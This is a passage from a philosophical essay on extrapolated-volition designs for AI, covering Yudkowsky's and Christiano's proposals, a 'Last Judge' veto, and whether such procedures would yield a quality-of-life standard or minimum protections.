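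Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures may lead to different stable results, and he doesn't mind as long as each result is a good place to live. That is reasonable if the results are different but all good. If one of them is terrible, someone has to recognise that, which requires a standard that doesn't come from the procedure.

### When people's reflections diverge

People may also keep disagreeing no matter how long they think. Two sisters might agree on every fact about the future and still differ on whether a short, intense life is better than a long, calm one. A questioner at Ku's talk raised the more worrying possibility that moral views depend heavily on how people compete for status. Some groups reward their members for refusing to reconsider certain beliefs. If those members would reject any further reflection, it isn't clear whether an AI that respects their wishes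 should extrapolate those wishes at all.

When predictions diverge, Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep options open and wait for people to decide. This works for decisions that can wait, but not if people must choose between two laws now, or if keeping one group's option open closes another's. In those cases the AI must weigh people's wishes against each other, and the theorems about combining many lives apply to idealised preferences as well as ordinary ones.

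Yudkowsky argues against trying to avoid this by giving each person a separate AI that follows her own volition. He objects that the programmers would have to set permanent rules for how the separate wishes interact, with no common process for changing them. He also raises the case of a six-month-old baby. Nothing in her mind amounts to a wish to become an ordinary adult, so an AI that followed only her volition might turn her into something no parent would recognise. A collective procedure lets other people protect her, but it also lets a majority overrule minorities on choices that should be left to them.

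### An answer nobody can check

In his 2012 essay *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, Porter complains that researchers want to leave hard philosophical problems, such as the nature of consciousness, to simulated human beings. One reply objects more generally that philosophical problems are hard because we don't know what procedure would give the right answer, whereas most long calculations are hard because they take too much work. If someone claimed to have a program that would solve the problem of free will in a thousand years of computing time, we would want to know how they knew it would work.

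This is a serious difficulty for every design in the table. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a response to Christiano, objects that he has formalised a way to hand the problem to simulated people but hasn't explained how they should solve it. If they have a method, we could try to start using it now, and if they don't, waiting longer may not help.

But people sometimes have good reason to trust a procedure before they know its results. Nobody in 1700 knew what matter was made of, yet it would have been sensible to trust careful experiment over the king's opinion. A judge who doesn't know whether a defendant is guilty can still know that a fair trial is a better guide than a coin toss. So the objection is too strong if it means that we must be able to answer a question ourselves before we can recognise a good way to investigate it.

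However, experiment earned trust through its successes, and moral reflection has a less clear record. Its best examples of success are changes such as the abolition of slavery, which nearly everyone now regards as progress. But we judge that record by our current views, which came from the same process. People at the end of a very different process might be just as pleased with their own record. Christiano's simulated person is at a further disadvantage because she can't learn how her decisions turn out in the real world.

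Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no before the AI went ahead. He is reluctant because he expects a better future to contain things that would horrify us. A judge from 1800 who was shown the United States in 2000 might have been delighted that slavery had ended. But even most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and the judge might have rejected the whole future because of it. The judge's veto could prevent a disaster, but it could also block moral progress that nobody today would recognise.

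### Would the result be a quality-of-life standard?

None of the five procedures would necessarily produce a definition of human quality of life, because people care about many things besides how well human lives go. They may want rare species to survive, promises to the dead to be kept, or someone to discover what happens inside black holes, even if nobody is better off. Some would give up their own well-being for God or their country. An accurate record of what people want after reflection would include such aims, and some of them might outweigh a small loss in quality of life.

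Quality of life would probably still matter a great deal. The extrapolation described on Arbital starts from everything people currently value, including life, health, pleasure and contentment, and revises the list in response to arguments. Very few people would conclude on reflection that they had been wrong to want their children to be healthy. But if reflection led people to some other end, an AI built on one of these designs would pursue that end. This would be a failure if its designers wanted a quality-of-life standard in particular, but if they wanted the standard only because they thought it described the human good, they would have reason to take the new end seriously.

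They could ask the simulated person only for the rule *v*, which scores a single life, instead of asking what the whole world should be like. The output would then be a quality-of-life standard by construction. This question is narrower and closer to experience, and a draft answer could be tested on real lives. Another process would still have to settle how to combine different people's scores and how much to care about anything besides quality of life.

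The simulated person could also start with existing standards, such as the lists of Nussbaum and VanderWeele, along with the main objections to each. She might then avoid the newer lists' mistake of overlooking play or learning. But the lists might also anchor her to familiar categories, so a careful designer would run some simulations with them and some without, and compare the results.

The standard could be most useful as a constraint on what the AI does while the procedure is unfinished. Suppose designers set minimum levels for health, safety, relationships and self-direction. The AI would have to keep people above these levels, or at least not push anyone below them, even if more computing power would help it work out its final goal. The levels would apply when the pointer offers the least protection, and they wouldn't have to be a complete account of the good.

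Permanent constraints are harder to justify. Yudkowsky warns against building extra rules into the starting procedure, because it is easier for people to add a rule later than to remove one that the AI already enforces. Designers could let people change the minimum levels by a large majority of actual votes, not by what voters would want if they were wiser. This would lose some of the benefit of idealised reflection, but the AI couldn't remove a protection merely by predicting that people would one day agree.
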